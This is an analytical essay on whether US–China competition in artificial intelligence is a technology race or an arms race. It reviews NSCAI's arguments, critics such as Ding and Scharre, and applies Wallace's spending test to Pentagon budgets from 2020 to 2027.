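*Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, which Michael Horowitz published in May 2018, opens with Putin's remark, then cites Schmidt on the need for a national strategy and Musk on world war. Horowitz then questions their shared premise, arguing that the effect of a technology often depends at least as much on how people and organisations use it as on what it can do. The British navy, for example, invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but at first saw it as a base for planes spotting targets for battleships. The Japanese and American navies used carriers as moving airfields and changed naval warfare. By this reasoning, the leader in AI might well not become the dominant power.

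Horowitz did not reject the phrase "arms race" altogether. In CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (September 2018), he predicted many AI arms races among countries and armed groups, rather than the single contest between the United States and China that he thought the mainstream media expected.

*Killer Apps* (2019), an essay by Scharre of CNAS, also starts with Putin, and three sentences later gives China's goal of leading by 2030. Scharre then calls the emerging arms-race story a mistaken view of AI's risks. In his opening, the words "the nation that leads" come before the quotation marks and are his own, so a careful critic was now introducing Putin's remark with the inference that reporters had drawn in September 2017.

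Other critics opened differently. In Defense One's *The Pursuit of AI Is More Than an Arms Race* (2018), Kania first asked whether the three powers were recklessly pursuing an arms race, then pointed out that the United States had so far been leading the way. Scharre returned to the subject in 2021 and opened with the researchers' letter of 2015. The Intercept (2019) opened with a Politico headline asking whether America was "ceding the future of AI to China," and complained that such articles never explained what the finish line was or what reaching it would do to society.

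Critics have good reason to begin with Putin's remark, because readers recognise it and it is a short statement of the opposing view. But each rebuttal also spreads the claim, and a reader who stops after the first paragraph has seen only the claim.

### Why the two statements fitted together

Putin's remark set the stakes by claiming that the leader in AI would rule the world. He gave no reason for thinking so, and Russia was unlikely to be that leader. The Moscow Times quotes him urging Russia to start work at once so as "not to wait in the back of the line." Without another country in the story, the remark was a striking claim by the president of a country that was behind in AI.

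China's plan supplied a plausible contender and a timetable, with targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030 and a government that had the money to pursue them. But the plan used the language of Chinese planning documents, about output and innovation centres, and did not explain what would happen to other countries if China met the targets. An American reading the plan alone might not have seen why it mattered if Chinese companies sold more AI products.

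Putin and the State Council probably meant different things by leading in AI. Putin went straight on to talk about monopoly, which suggests a lead so large that nobody else could compete. The State Council wanted China to be the main centre of innovation and to have a core AI industry worth a trillion yuan, and a country could achieve both while several others stayed close behind. Read together, the two statements seem to show that China intends to rule the world by about 2030, because Putin said that whoever leads in AI will rule the world and China intends to lead by then. That conclusion holds only if both meant the same thing by "lead". It also depends on Putin's claim about ruling the world, which he only asserted.

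The quotation was also useful because it came from Putin. An American official who said that the winner in AI would rule the world might have sounded as though he wanted a bigger budget, but writers could present Putin's remark as evidence of what America's rivals believed.

Some readers saw a race in the Chinese plan without relying on Putin's remark. *The Future of Destruction*, published by HDIAC, a US defence information centre, quoted the plan's sentence about major developed countries treating AI as a strategy for competitiveness and security, then found "all of the hallmarks of a new arms race." In that sentence, the State Council was describing what other countries, presumably including the United States, were already doing.

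### Was 2017 the turning point?

If the two statements started the race narrative, the press should have used the race frame more after the summer of 2017. CSET's two studies provide a rough test of this, though neither was designed for it.

*Mainframes* (2020), the study of Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs, sorted articles that used the Competition frame by purpose: to explain the state of the world, to motivate a change in policy, or to criticise the frame itself. Most used it to explain, although the shares for motivation and criticism grew over time. Defense One, which publishes opinion pieces, had more of both than Reuters. In the United States, the people who most often used the frame to motivate policy change came from technology companies, the Senate and the Defense Department, which fits Schmidt and Griffin. Abroad, they came most often from the French and Russian governments.

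*Contending Frames* (2021), the larger study, compared Competition with three other frames: World Without Work (AI replacing human labour), Economic Gold Rush (AI creating great wealth) and Killer Robots (weapons that choose their own targets). The counts below come from Imbrie and colleagues, and the share for the whole period is each frame's total divided by the 125,567 articles that mentioned AI.

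| Frame | Uses, 2012–2020 | Uses in 2020 | Share of AI articles, 2012–2020 | Share in 2020 | Share peaked in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1,702 | 728 | 1.4% | 1.3% | 2015 |
| World Without Work | 688 | 301 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 2015 |
| Economic Gold Rush | 670 | 337 | 0.5% | 0.6% | 2018 |
| Killer Robots | 480 | 96 | 0.4% | 0.2% | 2015 |

The Competition frame's share peaked in 2015, then fell and levelled out, and was higher in 2020 than in 2012. Imbrie and colleagues single out only one rise in 2017, in the Killer Robots frame, and suggest that *Slaughterbots*, a short film about autonomous weapons that went viral that year, may explain it.

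These figures are evidence against 2017 as the year the press took up the race frame. That year could still have felt like a turning point, because coverage of AI was growing quickly and a steady share of it meant many more articles. Of all the Competition uses in the nine years, 43 percent date from 2020. Someone who followed the news would have read about the AI race far more often than in 2015, even though it was no larger a part of what journalists wrote about AI.

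The test is weaker than it appears from the numbers, because CSET's search did not separate warnings about a race from calls to win one. Warnings may have declined after 2015 while calls to win increased, and the total would not show the change. Articles from autumn 2017 suggest such a shift, since they were usually about China overtaking America, while the signatories of 2015 had named no country. That is an impression from a few prominent articles, and neither study measured it.

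### What the counts leave out

The press-release services PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire produced about 30 percent of all the Competition uses, and PR Newswire alone had more than three times as many as The New York Times. Companies made up over half of the organisations named in Competition articles, while foreign governments made up 1.4 percent. Much of what Imbrie and colleagues counted was therefore probably about business rivalry.

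The search also missed articles. The researchers checked a sample of 250 and found six that arguably should have counted towards a frame, which they considered few. If that rate held for all the AI articles, the search missed about 3,000, nearly as many as the 3,207 it found, though the sample is too small for a firm estimate. The database also left out The Wall Street Journal, The Washington Post and MIT Technology Review, so the search could not find the Journal's "The New Arms Race in AI" of March 2018 or the Review's report on Griffin.

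Both studies counted journalism, which is the larger gap for tracing the narrative in Washington. They did not search the think-tank reports, congressional hearings and budget requests where security analysts do most of their arguing. *Battlefield Singularity* would appear in either count only if a journalist wrote about it, while a software company's press release promising "strategic advantage" through AI might be included. A report that a few dozen officials read closely can affect policy more than hundreds of news stories, and a count of news stories cannot measure whether those officials believed what they read.

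## The case that AI was a race the United States had to win

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in a 2018 defense bill. Members of Congress and the secretaries of defense and commerce chose its members, according to The Washington Times (2021). The fifteen commissioners published their final report, about 750 pages long, in March 2021. Eric Schmidt and Robert Work, who led the commission, wrote in their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* that "we must win the AI competition that is intensifying strategic competition with China."

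Schmidt and Work describe something closer to a technology race, and their letter never mentions an arms race. Evidence that military spending on AI is not growing abnormally fast therefore does not answer their argument.

### Technology and national power

Their argument rests on the historical claim that countries that adopt a general-purpose technology early become much stronger than those that adopt it late. Scharre notes in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* that Europe, China and India had similar levels of industry per head in 1790, but by 1900 Europe had 62 percent of world manufacturing and China had 6 percent. India's share fell from about a quarter to less than 2 percent. Between 1830 and 1890, Britain and Germany more than doubled their output per person, while Russia, which industrialised late, raised its output by 7 percent.

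Small differences in growth add up over decades. A country whose output per person grows by 2 percent a year will more than triple it in sixty years, while a country growing at 1 percent will not quite double it. For this reason, Scharre expects the larger gains from AI to come from civilian uses.

The commissioners expected military effects much sooner. In *Joint Written Testimony* to two House committees, Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2021) warned that American forces could lose their technical advantage within a decade unless they adopted AI faster. They argued that people could not keep up with AI-enabled cyber attacks, drone swarms or missile raids without help from machines, so a country that defended itself without AI would be inviting disaster.

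Schmidt had given a historical example the year before in *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?* (2020), a Belfer Center essay he wrote with the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison. Germany led in developing submarines before the First World War and so understood them first. British admirals learned what submarines could do in 1914, when one sank three of their cruisers in a morning. By then they had spent heavily on a fleet that was already largely obsolete. Allison and Schmidt inferred that the leader in AI would be the first to know which of today's weapons AI makes useless. The example supports that inference, but it is weaker evidence that the first to know will win, because Germany lost the war.

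### A rival that had set dates

Advocates of racing cited China's 2017 plan. Gregory Allen also asked Chinese officials what they thought, during four trips to China in the second half of 2018 that he described in CNAS's *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019). In October 2018, Xi Jinping led a Politburo study session on AI, a format the leadership reserves for its most important subjects. He told the members that China must be in the front ranks of AI theory and hold the core technologies in its own hands. Allen also found that Chinese leaders thought they had met their 2020 target by mid-2018. A Tsinghua University study from July 2018 described AI as a race of "two giants," China and the United States.

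Allison and Schmidt listed evidence that China was catching up. For every dollar Americans spent through mobile payments, Chinese consumers spent $50. Chinese teams took the top five places in a 2018 international facial recognition contest, and China was about to overtake the United States in the most-cited tenth of AI papers. Some of these measures mostly reflect China's size or its weaker privacy protection. Allison and Schmidt conceded that patents vary in quality and that China remained behind in breakthrough papers.

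They forecast that the United States would keep a narrow lead for five years and that China would then pass it quickly. NSCAI was more cautious in 2021, giving China a reasonable chance of becoming the leading centre of AI innovation within ten years. In *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, it acknowledged that the leading indexes still put the United States ahead.

Allison and Schmidt also cared which country led because of how China is governed. Vanian (2020), in *Former Google chief Eric Schmidt warns of China's "high-tech authoritarianism"*, reported Schmidt's fear that Chinese leadership in AI would spread that system worldwide. Allison and Schmidt thought AI might remove an old weakness of dictatorships, the central authority's difficulty in knowing what more than a billion people are doing. This reason for wanting America to win applies whether or not China's leaders thought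 they were in a race.

### From Chinese companies to the Chinese army

Allen argued that commercial and military AI in China were not separate, so even a Chinese company selling better face-recognition software could be a security concern for the United States. Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law lets the government compel companies to help the security services, and the 2017 plan made military-civilian integration official policy. In 2018 the government named five "AI Champions," including SenseTime, a computer-vision company. SenseTime's consumer products used the same infrastructure and technology as the systems it supplied to police and intelligence agencies.

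Allen thought China was using foreign technology better than the Soviet Union had. Well into the 1980s, Soviet planners gave illegally imported chip-making equipment to the military first, so their industry never grew large enough to compete abroad. China used foreign technology to build companies that could sell to the world. Its army then benefited from larger budgets, more engineers and cheaper parts, and the country became less vulnerable to American sanctions.

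This is strong evidence that the Chinese state could call on civilian advances, but it does not measure how often the state did so or how well the technology worked for soldiers. Chinese companies also depended on the United States. DJI, which made 74 percent of the world's consumer drones, wrote its flight software in Palo Alto, and American parts made up about 35 percent of its material costs.

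### Would an early lead last?

The case for urgency needs more than a strong rival, because coming first would matter much less if the second country could easily catch up a few years later. In its *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* (2020), NSCAI wrote that those who win in "computing, data, and talent" will be able to win "a much larger game."

Technical standards are the clearest example of a lasting lead. Qualcomm, an American chip company, developed much of the technology in the CDMA mobile-phone standard, and no phone could use CDMA networks without its patents. Allen reported that the Chinese government wanted a similar position in AI. To show what can happen to a company without one, he described how ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, went quickly from profit to near-bankruptcy when Washington cut off its American components.

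Online services can also keep an early lead, because each new user makes a service more useful to the others. Schmidt (2022), in *AI, Great Power Competition & National Security*, expected only a handful of large platforms to survive in each field. If those platforms were Chinese, Beijing could collect their users' data and threaten to cut off service in a crisis.

Talent was another advantage for the leader, then the United States. The Tsinghua study counted 5,518 top AI researchers there and 977 in China. Allison and Schmidt pointed out that America can recruit from the whole world, while only about a thousand foreign-born people had become Chinese citizens in the previous year.

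The argument is weaker for data and for AI systems themselves. Allen noted that a large store of health records doesn't help build a driverless car, and that developers can sometimes generate training data by simulation. Some researchers at leading Western institutions told him that others quickly reproduce their breakthroughs. Schmidt wrote that arms control for AI would be difficult because people can easily copy a trained system and run it on fairly small machines. This would also make a lead difficult to keep.

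Allison and Schmidt's own history also raises a problem for their case. They wrote that American technology companies still placed their Chinese competitors in the third tier in 2015, and that by 2020 China was a full peer. If China closed the gap that fast, early leads in AI were not very durable. A defender could plausibly reply that the American lead was never large enough to lock in, or that China had protected its home market, but would then need to explain how large a lead has to be before it lasts.

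### A slow government

A reader who doubts parts of this case might still want more urgency. Schmidt and Work quoted Henry Kissinger's observation that leaders have the most freedom to act when they know the least, and that by the time they know enough it is often too late. The commissioners from business were frustrated because they had seen large organisations adopt AI and knew it was possible.

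They asked the government to double non-defence spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, and to spend perhaps $35 billion on reviving American chip-making. Schmidt and Work expected federal spending eventually to reach hundreds of billions of dollars, and compared it with President Eisenhower's spending on interstate highways. VentureBeat quoted Schmidt as saying that "to win in AI, we need more money, more talent, stronger leadership."

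Some of the commissioners worked for companies that might benefit. Safra Catz ran Oracle, and two others, Andrew Moore of Google and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, abstained from two chapters because of perceived conflicts of interest. These ties are a reason to check their figures, though people who run large computing businesses are also well placed to know what AI requires.

The commission wanted limits on the competition. It asked Washington to affirm that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, to seek the same promise from Russia and China, and to talk with its competitors about how AI might make a crisis worse. Allison and Schmidt thought the United States and China should explore limits on racing, as Washington and Moscow had after the Cuban missile crisis.

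### What the urgency helped to bring about

Four new institutions and policies followed within about eighteen months of Putin's remark, but the race frame did not contribute equally to all of them.

The Pentagon set up the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in June 2018 to spread AI across the armed services. Its origins go back to Project Maven, which used machine learning to analyse drone video and whose head became the centre's first director. Robert Work started Maven in April 2017, three months before China published its plan, and his founding memo cited the need to keep ahead of increasingly capable adversaries. Rivalry therefore contributed to the centre's creation, but China's plan and Putin's remark can at most have sped it up.

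The Defense Department wrote its first AI strategy in 2018 and published a summary in February 2019. The strategy cited Chinese and Russian investment in military AI as a threat to American advantages, but, as Scharre notes, it also called for AI systems that are "resilient, robust, reliable, and secure." The race frame clearly helped to justify the strategy, though the department already had Maven and the new centre and would probably have written one anyway.

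President Trump launched the American AI Initiative by executive order on 11 February 2019. The order, titled "Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence," told agencies to prioritize AI research in their budgets but gave them no new money. Allison and Schmidt called Trump's statements on AI "essentially rhetorical." The commissioners also complained in 2021 that the government championed AI leadership "in speeches and memorandums" while committing few resources. They said documents such as the executive order did not amount to a plan.

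The commission is the best evidence that a sense of urgency led Washington to act. Congress created it less than a year after Putin's remark, which suggests a connection but does not prove one. The commission influenced legislation before it finished its work. In their testimony, Schmidt and colleagues thanked Congress for adopting a number of their recommendations in the previous year's defence bill. Congress also requested work on a national research resource, which the commission had recommended as a way to give academics and smaller companies access to computing power and data. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, said in The Wire China's *The Bridge Builder* (2022) that the commission's report was not one of those government reports "that go on a shelf."

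Even so, after more than three years of race talk, the commissioners found the government "a long way from being 'AI-ready.'" The sense of urgency had led to new offices and strategies, but to far less funding or trained staff.

### Ding's objection

Jeffrey Ding, whose 2018 study traced the origins of China's plan, later made the most serious objection to the historical part of the argument. He set it out in full in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024).

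Ding thinks general-purpose technologies raise productivity most when ordinary companies in many industries have learned to use them, which can take decades. The country that gains most is therefore the one that spreads the technology best, not, as many people assume, the one that dominates a new industry early and takes most of the profits before others catch up. To spread the technology, a country needs a large supply of competent engineers more than it needs a few brilliant inventors.

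Ding tests this on three industrial revolutions. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemicals and Europeans did much of the most advanced science, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding argues that this happened because Americans trained mechanical engineers in large numbers and spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through many industries. In the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. It did not, and Ding credits the wider use of computers across the American economy.

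Three cases is a small sample, and Japan's long slump after its financial crash also had other causes. Ding's theory is about long-run economic growth, so it applies less to a war in which one side has better AI for a few years.

The industrial-revolution figures fit the view that adoption matters more than invention at least as well as they fit the race frame. Russia fell behind because it industrialised late, regardless of who invented the steam engine. Allison and Schmidt partly accepted this point. They wrote that China would have the advantage if the next decade was about putting AI to use, because it had more data and cheaper workers to prepare it, and that the United States would have the advantage if the decade was about breakthroughs. Ding, however, studied how widely Chinese businesses adopt new technology and found that China is worse at spreading innovations than at producing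 them.

Much of the commission's programme still makes sense despite the objection, since thousands of fellowships, wider access to computing and a government that can use AI would all help the technology spread. The deadlines are harder to defend, because if the gains take decades and depend on adoption, getting a new technique a few years after a rival does little harm.

### If AI speeds up its own research

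The best reply is that AI may not behave like electricity, because AI can help researchers build better AI, while a power station does little to help design the next one. NSCAI's *Final Report* makes this point briefly, saying that advances in AI "build on themselves and confer significant first-mover advantages." The report also denies that AI is comparable to a general-purpose technology like electricity, though its next sentence borrows Thomas Edison's description of electricity.

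Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, stated the reply more directly in a January 2025 essay supporting controls on chip exports to China. He wrote that a temporary lead might become a durable advantage because AI systems can eventually help make smarter ones.

Suppose one country is six months ahead when its AI becomes good enough to double the speed of its research. Over the next six months it makes as much progress as it would have made in a year at the old pace, while its rival makes six months' worth and only then reaches the same doubling. The rival is still six months behind in time, but the gap in what their systems can do has doubled. If each advance speeds up the next, that gap keeps growing.

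For this to matter, the leader has to use its better systems within those six months, before the rival has them. That is easier to imagine for cyber attacks than for hospitals or factories, where Ding's point about slow adoption still applies. The leader also has to stop its rival from copying the systems, which Schmidt thought was easy to do. Advanced chips are much harder to copy, which is a good reason for the commission's advice to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chip-making.

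Schmidt's own views shifted in 2025. In March, he, Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang took rapid AI self-improvement seriously in *Superintelligence Strategy* but opposed a crash programme to achieve it first, partly because a rival that feared losing might sabotage the programme. In August, he and Selina Xu argued in The New York Times that Silicon Valley's fixation on surpassing human intelligence could leave America behind China in using existing AI. That is close to Ding's advice, though Schmidt still offered it as a way to stay ahead of China.

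## The case that the competition was not an arms race

Schmidt and his fellow commissioners were mostly describing a technology race, but the phrase "AI arms race" spread. In *Beyond The AI Arms Race*, published in Foreign Affairs in November 2018, Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding counted fewer than 300 Google results for the phrase from before 2016 and more than 50,000 by the time of publication. Google's totals are unreliable, but a rise that large is probably real.

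Several other analysts objected to the phrase in print: Elsa Kania in April 2018, Heather Roff in 2019, Alexander Pascal and Tim Hwang later that year, and Paul Scharre in 2021. None of them denied that the United States and China were competing. Kania wanted more American funding for AI talent and basic research, and Pascal and Hwang called American leadership in AI imperative. Their arguments against the label, some much stronger than others, were that AI is not a weapon, that the two countries' research is intertwined, that one country's gain need not be the other's loss, and that militaries spend too little on AI for an arms race.

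### AI is not a weapon

In Defense One, Kania pointed out that "artificial intelligence" is a catch-all term for many techniques. She expected the first military uses to include cyber security, electronic warfare, video analysis, logistics and predicting when equipment will need repair. Most of these improve existing forces, and none is a weapon that a rival could count.

In a 2019 issue of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on the global AI competition, Roff, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, similarly argued that the arms-race framing was inaccurate and potentially dangerous. The editors wrote in their introduction that the usual comparison with the nuclear arms race is misleading because AI is many technologies and most of their uses are probably not military.

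James Lewis of CEPA argued that people can support any story about who is ahead in AI by carefully selecting from statistics such as research spending, numbers of researchers and business adoption. He thought company revenue and market share were the most reliable measures, because dozens of companies chasing profit do most of the work on AI. He noted that nobody spoke of an "internet arms race" 25 years earlier, although the internet changed a great deal.

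These critics are right that there cannot be an arms race in AI as a whole, because AI is not itself a weapon. Michael Horowitz, in the CNAS article that predicted many AI arms races, agreed that AI is more like the combustion engine than a weapon. But steel and steam engines were not weapons either, and Britain and Germany still raced to build warships with them. The argument therefore leaves open whether there is an arms race in a particular product of AI, such as drones that find their own targets.

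The argument against the arms-race frame also has a drawback, which Kania accepted. If AI is not a weapon and private companies spread it everywhere, arms control will not work well on it. By 13 April 2018, 26 states had called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Kania doubted that any major military would restrict its own use of such weapons, or that anyone could verify it if one did. The researchers who signed the 2015 open letter had used "arms race" because they wanted a treaty, so dropping the phrase also weakens their case for one.

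### Shared research and shared gains

An arms race usually involves two sides working in secret against each other, but AI research in the late 2010s involved open cooperation between China and the United States. Nextgov's *Don't Call It an 'Arms Race'* (2019) gave several examples. Kai-Fu Lee, who used to run Google's operations in China, had an AI training institute there that drew on North American computer scientists. The Chinese search company Baidu belonged to the Partnership on AI, an American-based consortium on safe AI development. Chinese and American researchers also wrote papers together and worked on similar problems.

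This is good evidence that separating the two research communities would hurt both, but weaker evidence that their governments were not arming against each other, since Britain and Germany traded heavily while they built battleships. Kania herself thought some of the exchanges deserved scrutiny, because Chinese policy was to pass civilian advances to the army.

Zwetsloot and his co-authors reviewed Lee's book *AI Superpowers*, which predicted that China would soon match or overtake the United States in AI. They agreed with Lee that both countries could gain. Lee wanted readers to think of the early export of steam engines and lightbulbs, and he cited a PricewaterhouseCoopers estimate that AI could add nearly $16 trillion to world output by 2030, with 70 percent going to the United States and China.

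They thought, however, that Lee had exaggerated China's strengths and so encouraged the race thinking he warned against. Lee called China the "Saudi Arabia of data," but data is mostly useful for problems related to what it records. Records of what Chinese readers click on will do little for an army. Insiders at Tencent, the owner of the messaging app WeChat, said the company struggled even to combine data from its own departments. China's much-quoted $150 billion semiconductor fund had invested only $12 billion since 2014, while the South Korean company Samsung had spent nearly $27 billion on chips in 2017 alone.

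The argument about shared gains works for prosperity but not for power, which is relative. Suppose AI makes the American economy 10 percent larger and the Chinese economy 20 percent larger. Both populations would be better off, but the balance of power would shift towards China. A strategist who cares about that balance can still worry while accepting everything in the Foreign Affairs article about mutual gains.

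In *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*, Pascal and Hwang (2019) questioned what countries were racing towards. Machine learning has uses ranging from recognising objects in photographs to composing symphonies, and they could not see what it would mean for a country to "win" at it. They wanted the United States to lead, by which they meant shaping the rules, spreading the benefits widely and keeping great-power competition from ending in catastrophe, all of which requires talking to China.

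Their question is still debated. In July 2025 the Trump administration called its AI plan "Winning the AI Race," and Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* criticised it for treating AI as a contest with a single finish line and a single victor. *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), an anthology from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, also criticises this view of AI.

The strongest candidate for a finish line is the point at which AI speeds up AI research so much that a small lead becomes permanent. Pascal and Hwang did not consider it. They expected AI to bring only incremental improvements to existing weapons, drones and battlefield awareness for the foreseeable future. That forecast was reasonable in 2019 but now looks too cautious, at least about drones.

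In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), Katja Grace, founder of the research group AI Impacts, argues that even with a finish line, the situation is not clearly an arms race, because going fast is not clearly good, "even selfishly." She admits that this is hard to get across when the developers say they are racing and behave as if they are. For her, whether it is a race depends on what the competitors stand to gain, while most other critics look at what governments do and spend.

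### Scharre's spending test

Scharre made the only quantitative argument. He borrowed his test from the political scientist Michael Wallace, who studied in 1979 whether arms races lead to war. Wallace found that 23 of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race escalated to war, compared with 3 of the 71 that did not follow one.

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre lists Wallace's conditions for an arms race. The two countries must have roughly comparable capabilities and closely interdependent foreign and defence policies. Both must increase military spending abnormally fast at the same time, because of their rivalry rather than domestic politics. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10 percent, which may reach 20 or 25.

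Scharre thought that the United States and China arguably met the conditions for an arms race on capabilities and interdependence, but that AI did not meet the one on spending. He cited an estimate by Bloomberg Government, a research service, that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in the 2020 fiscal year, about 0.7 percent of a budget of more than $700 billion.

But spending can grow quickly and still be a small share of a budget. If AI spending had risen from $1 billion to $5 billion in the previous two years, it would have more than doubled each year on average and still have been 0.7 percent of the total. Scharre gives no figure for an earlier year and none for China, so his numbers cannot show how fast either country's spending was growing.

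AI's small share of the budget does support Scharre's argument in another way, which he does not spell out. Wallace's rule applies to a country's whole military budget, and AI spending, at 0.7 percent of the total, can hardly change how fast that budget grows. To lift total growth from 5 percent to 10 in a single year, AI spending would have had to rise by about $35 billion, to eight times its level. Scharre's conclusion was therefore sound for the United States in 2020.

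Scharre describes the $5 billion estimate as rough because nobody can count AI systems as they count ships or missiles. It covers research but not purchases, and spending on software inside a fighter aircraft can easily be missed because it falls under the aircraft's budget. He later told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that AI accounted for roughly 1 percent of the defence budget.

*Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (Sample 1997) reports substantial objections to both the index in Wallace's test and his choice of disputes. The index multiplies the two countries' growth rates, after smoothing them over several years, so a country growing at 40 percent and a rival growing at 5 percent score twice as high as two countries each growing at 10 percent, although the second pair looks much more like an arms race. It makes more sense to check each country's growth separately.

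### The same test on the 2027 budget

The Pentagon's requests have changed greatly since 2020. For the fiscal year that began on 1 October 2026, it asked Congress for $1.45 trillion, of which $350 billion depends on a separate one-off bill. The table uses the *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) from the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense. It also includes two earlier figures for comparison: the Pentagon's 2026 request for autonomous systems, reported in DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026), and the Bloomberg estimate that Scharre used.

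| US military spending, in billions of dollars | Earlier figure | 2027 request | 2027 request without the one-off bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1,009.1 (2026, enacted) | 1,450.0 (up 44%) | 1,100.0 (up 9%) |
| Autonomous and remotely operated systems | 13.4 (2026, requested) | 54.0 (up 303%) | 14.8 (up 10%) |
| AI, and networks for joint command | 5 (2020, estimated) | 58.5 (up 42% a year) | 12.5 (up 14% a year) |

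Adjusting for inflation would lower each percentage by a few points. The last row is the least reliable, because the 2020 estimate counted only AI research, while the 2027 figure adds computing centres and the networks that connect the different services. The row above it includes drones that people fly, so not all of that money is for AI. The $12.5 billion may also be up to $2.9 billion too high, because the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists two smaller AI items in the one-off bill.

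Whether the United States passes Wallace's threshold therefore depends almost entirely on the one-off bill. With the bill, total spending grows by 44 percent, far more than he considered normal. Spending on AI and drones would also be large enough to affect the total, as it was not in 2020, because the bill's $102.5 billion for AI, drones and defences against drones equals about 10 percent of all military spending in 2026. Without the bill, total spending and spending on autonomous systems grow at around his threshold or slightly below it, and AI returns to about 1 percent of the budget.

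Congress may well not pass the $1.1 trillion proposed for defence in 2027. UA.News' *US Senate subcommittee proposes $1.1 trillion for defense in 2027* reported that lawmakers had not yet advanced the bill. According to Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF*, Senator Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending panel, said that Congress was out of time to pass it and that he expected a final figure nearer $1 trillion. That would be roughly what the Pentagon received in 2026.

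Funding proposals for the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group differ widely. The Pentagon asked for up to $54.6 billion, a rise of more than 24,000 percent from the group's $225.9 million in 2026. Senators instead proposed an additional $3 billion, about 13 times the 2026 sum, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. These growth rates mean little because the Pentagon created the office in 2025, just as a small share of the budget meant little about growth.

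Even if the one-off bill passes, the 44 percent rise in a single year would exaggerate the trend. The Pentagon describes much of the AI and drone money as a multi-year investment, and its head, Pete Hegseth, has called the roughly $50 billion for autonomous systems a one-time request. Wallace measured what states actually spent, and the Pentagon spends one-off money slowly. Almost a year after Congress approved the previous such sum, the Pentagon had committed only half of it, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. The committee also calculated that its own recommended budget, a record in real terms, was 3.22 percent of national income, well below the Cold War average.

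Wallace also asked why spending is growing. The Pentagon lists deterring China among its four main lines of effort, which fits a rivalry. But when Lieutenant General Steven Whitney explained the drone request to reporters, he cited Ukraine's ability to fight drones with drones cheaply and on a large scale. Other large sums would go toward reviving American mining and manufacturing or repairing barracks. Rivalry with China explains some of the growth, but these documents don't show how much.

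### China's side, and the data centres

Wallace's definition requires two countries, and the evidence on China is thin. Its government publishes no budget for military AI. It announced a 7.2 percent increase in its overall defence budget for each year from 2023 to 2025, when Chinese consumer prices were barely rising. That rate is above Wallace's normal range but below his threshold. Many foreign analysts believe the official budget leaves out much military spending, but this would not change the growth rate if the omitted share stayed constant.

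These figures do not fit the strict sense of "arms race." If Congress funded the 2027 request in full, the American side could be called a rapid build-up. The competition would become an arms race if China then responded with growth on the same scale.

Commercial spending on data centres is growing by well over 10 percent a year. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta raised their combined capital spending by more than half in 2024, largely to build data centres, and have kept raising it. But this money does not belong in Wallace's test, because the companies are spending their own funds to compete for customers. Scharre made the same point in 2021, writing that adding private investment would make the totals larger and the word "arms" less accurate. The figures support calling the competition a "technology race" among companies as well as countries.

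Military and commercial spending on AI are beginning to overlap. The largest AI item in the Pentagon's request is $46 billion for government-owned computing infrastructure, which would buy much the same chips and buildings that companies are buying. An analyst could reasonably count it as military spending or as part of the technology race.

Spending is also a poor measure of a buildup in cheap weapons. The Pentagon's drone programme set out in December 2025 to buy about 340,000 small drones over two years for $1 billion, according to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production*. That is about $3,000 each, and about a tenth of one percent of the 2026 budget in total. Hegseth wants to go from thousands of autonomous systems to hundreds of thousands and eventually millions. Scharre notes that many scholars would accept a rapid increase in military forces as evidence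 of an arms race, so a count of drones would show one side racing even though spending would show almost no sign of it. If Congress refuses the one-off money, the Pentagon may give up some expensive conventional weapons to pay for drones, which would change its forces quickly without raising its budget.

### An arms race in speed

Scharre thought "security dilemma" described the competition better. The term doesn't require abnormal spending, which is useful because military AI can be dangerous while it is still cheap. But without a threshold, almost any military rivalry can count as a security dilemma, and no budget figure could show that the AI competition is not one.

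Scharre called one form the dilemma could take an "arms race in speed." If one country automates part of its forces to react faster, its rival's commanders have less time to decide, so they hand more decisions to machines too. The first country loses its advantage and automates further. Neither side ends up ahead, but both have given up some control over the use of force. At some point, he writes, the pace would push people out of the decisions altogether.

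Militaries already let machines act alone in a few cases, such as defending a ship or a base against incoming missiles. Scharre worried about extending this to wider areas of war. Political leaders might then be unable to limit or end a conflict, because their own forces would act faster than the leaders could decide.

His closest example comes from finance. High-frequency traders use programs that buy and sell in milliseconds, and these have contributed to sudden price swings called "flash crashes." Regulators responded with circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically when a price moves too fast. States have no regulator to impose such a pause, so they would have to agree on one themselves.

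Scharre meant "arms race" in the broader, metaphorical sense that biologists use. Richard Dawkins and John Krebs wrote in 1979 about arms races between species, in which predators and prey keep adapting to each other. Faster predators favour faster prey, and after many generations both run faster but neither is safer or better fed. Scharre concedes that this is not an arms race as security scholars use the term. He spends half his article arguing against the label, but keeps its idea of wasted effort and loss of control.

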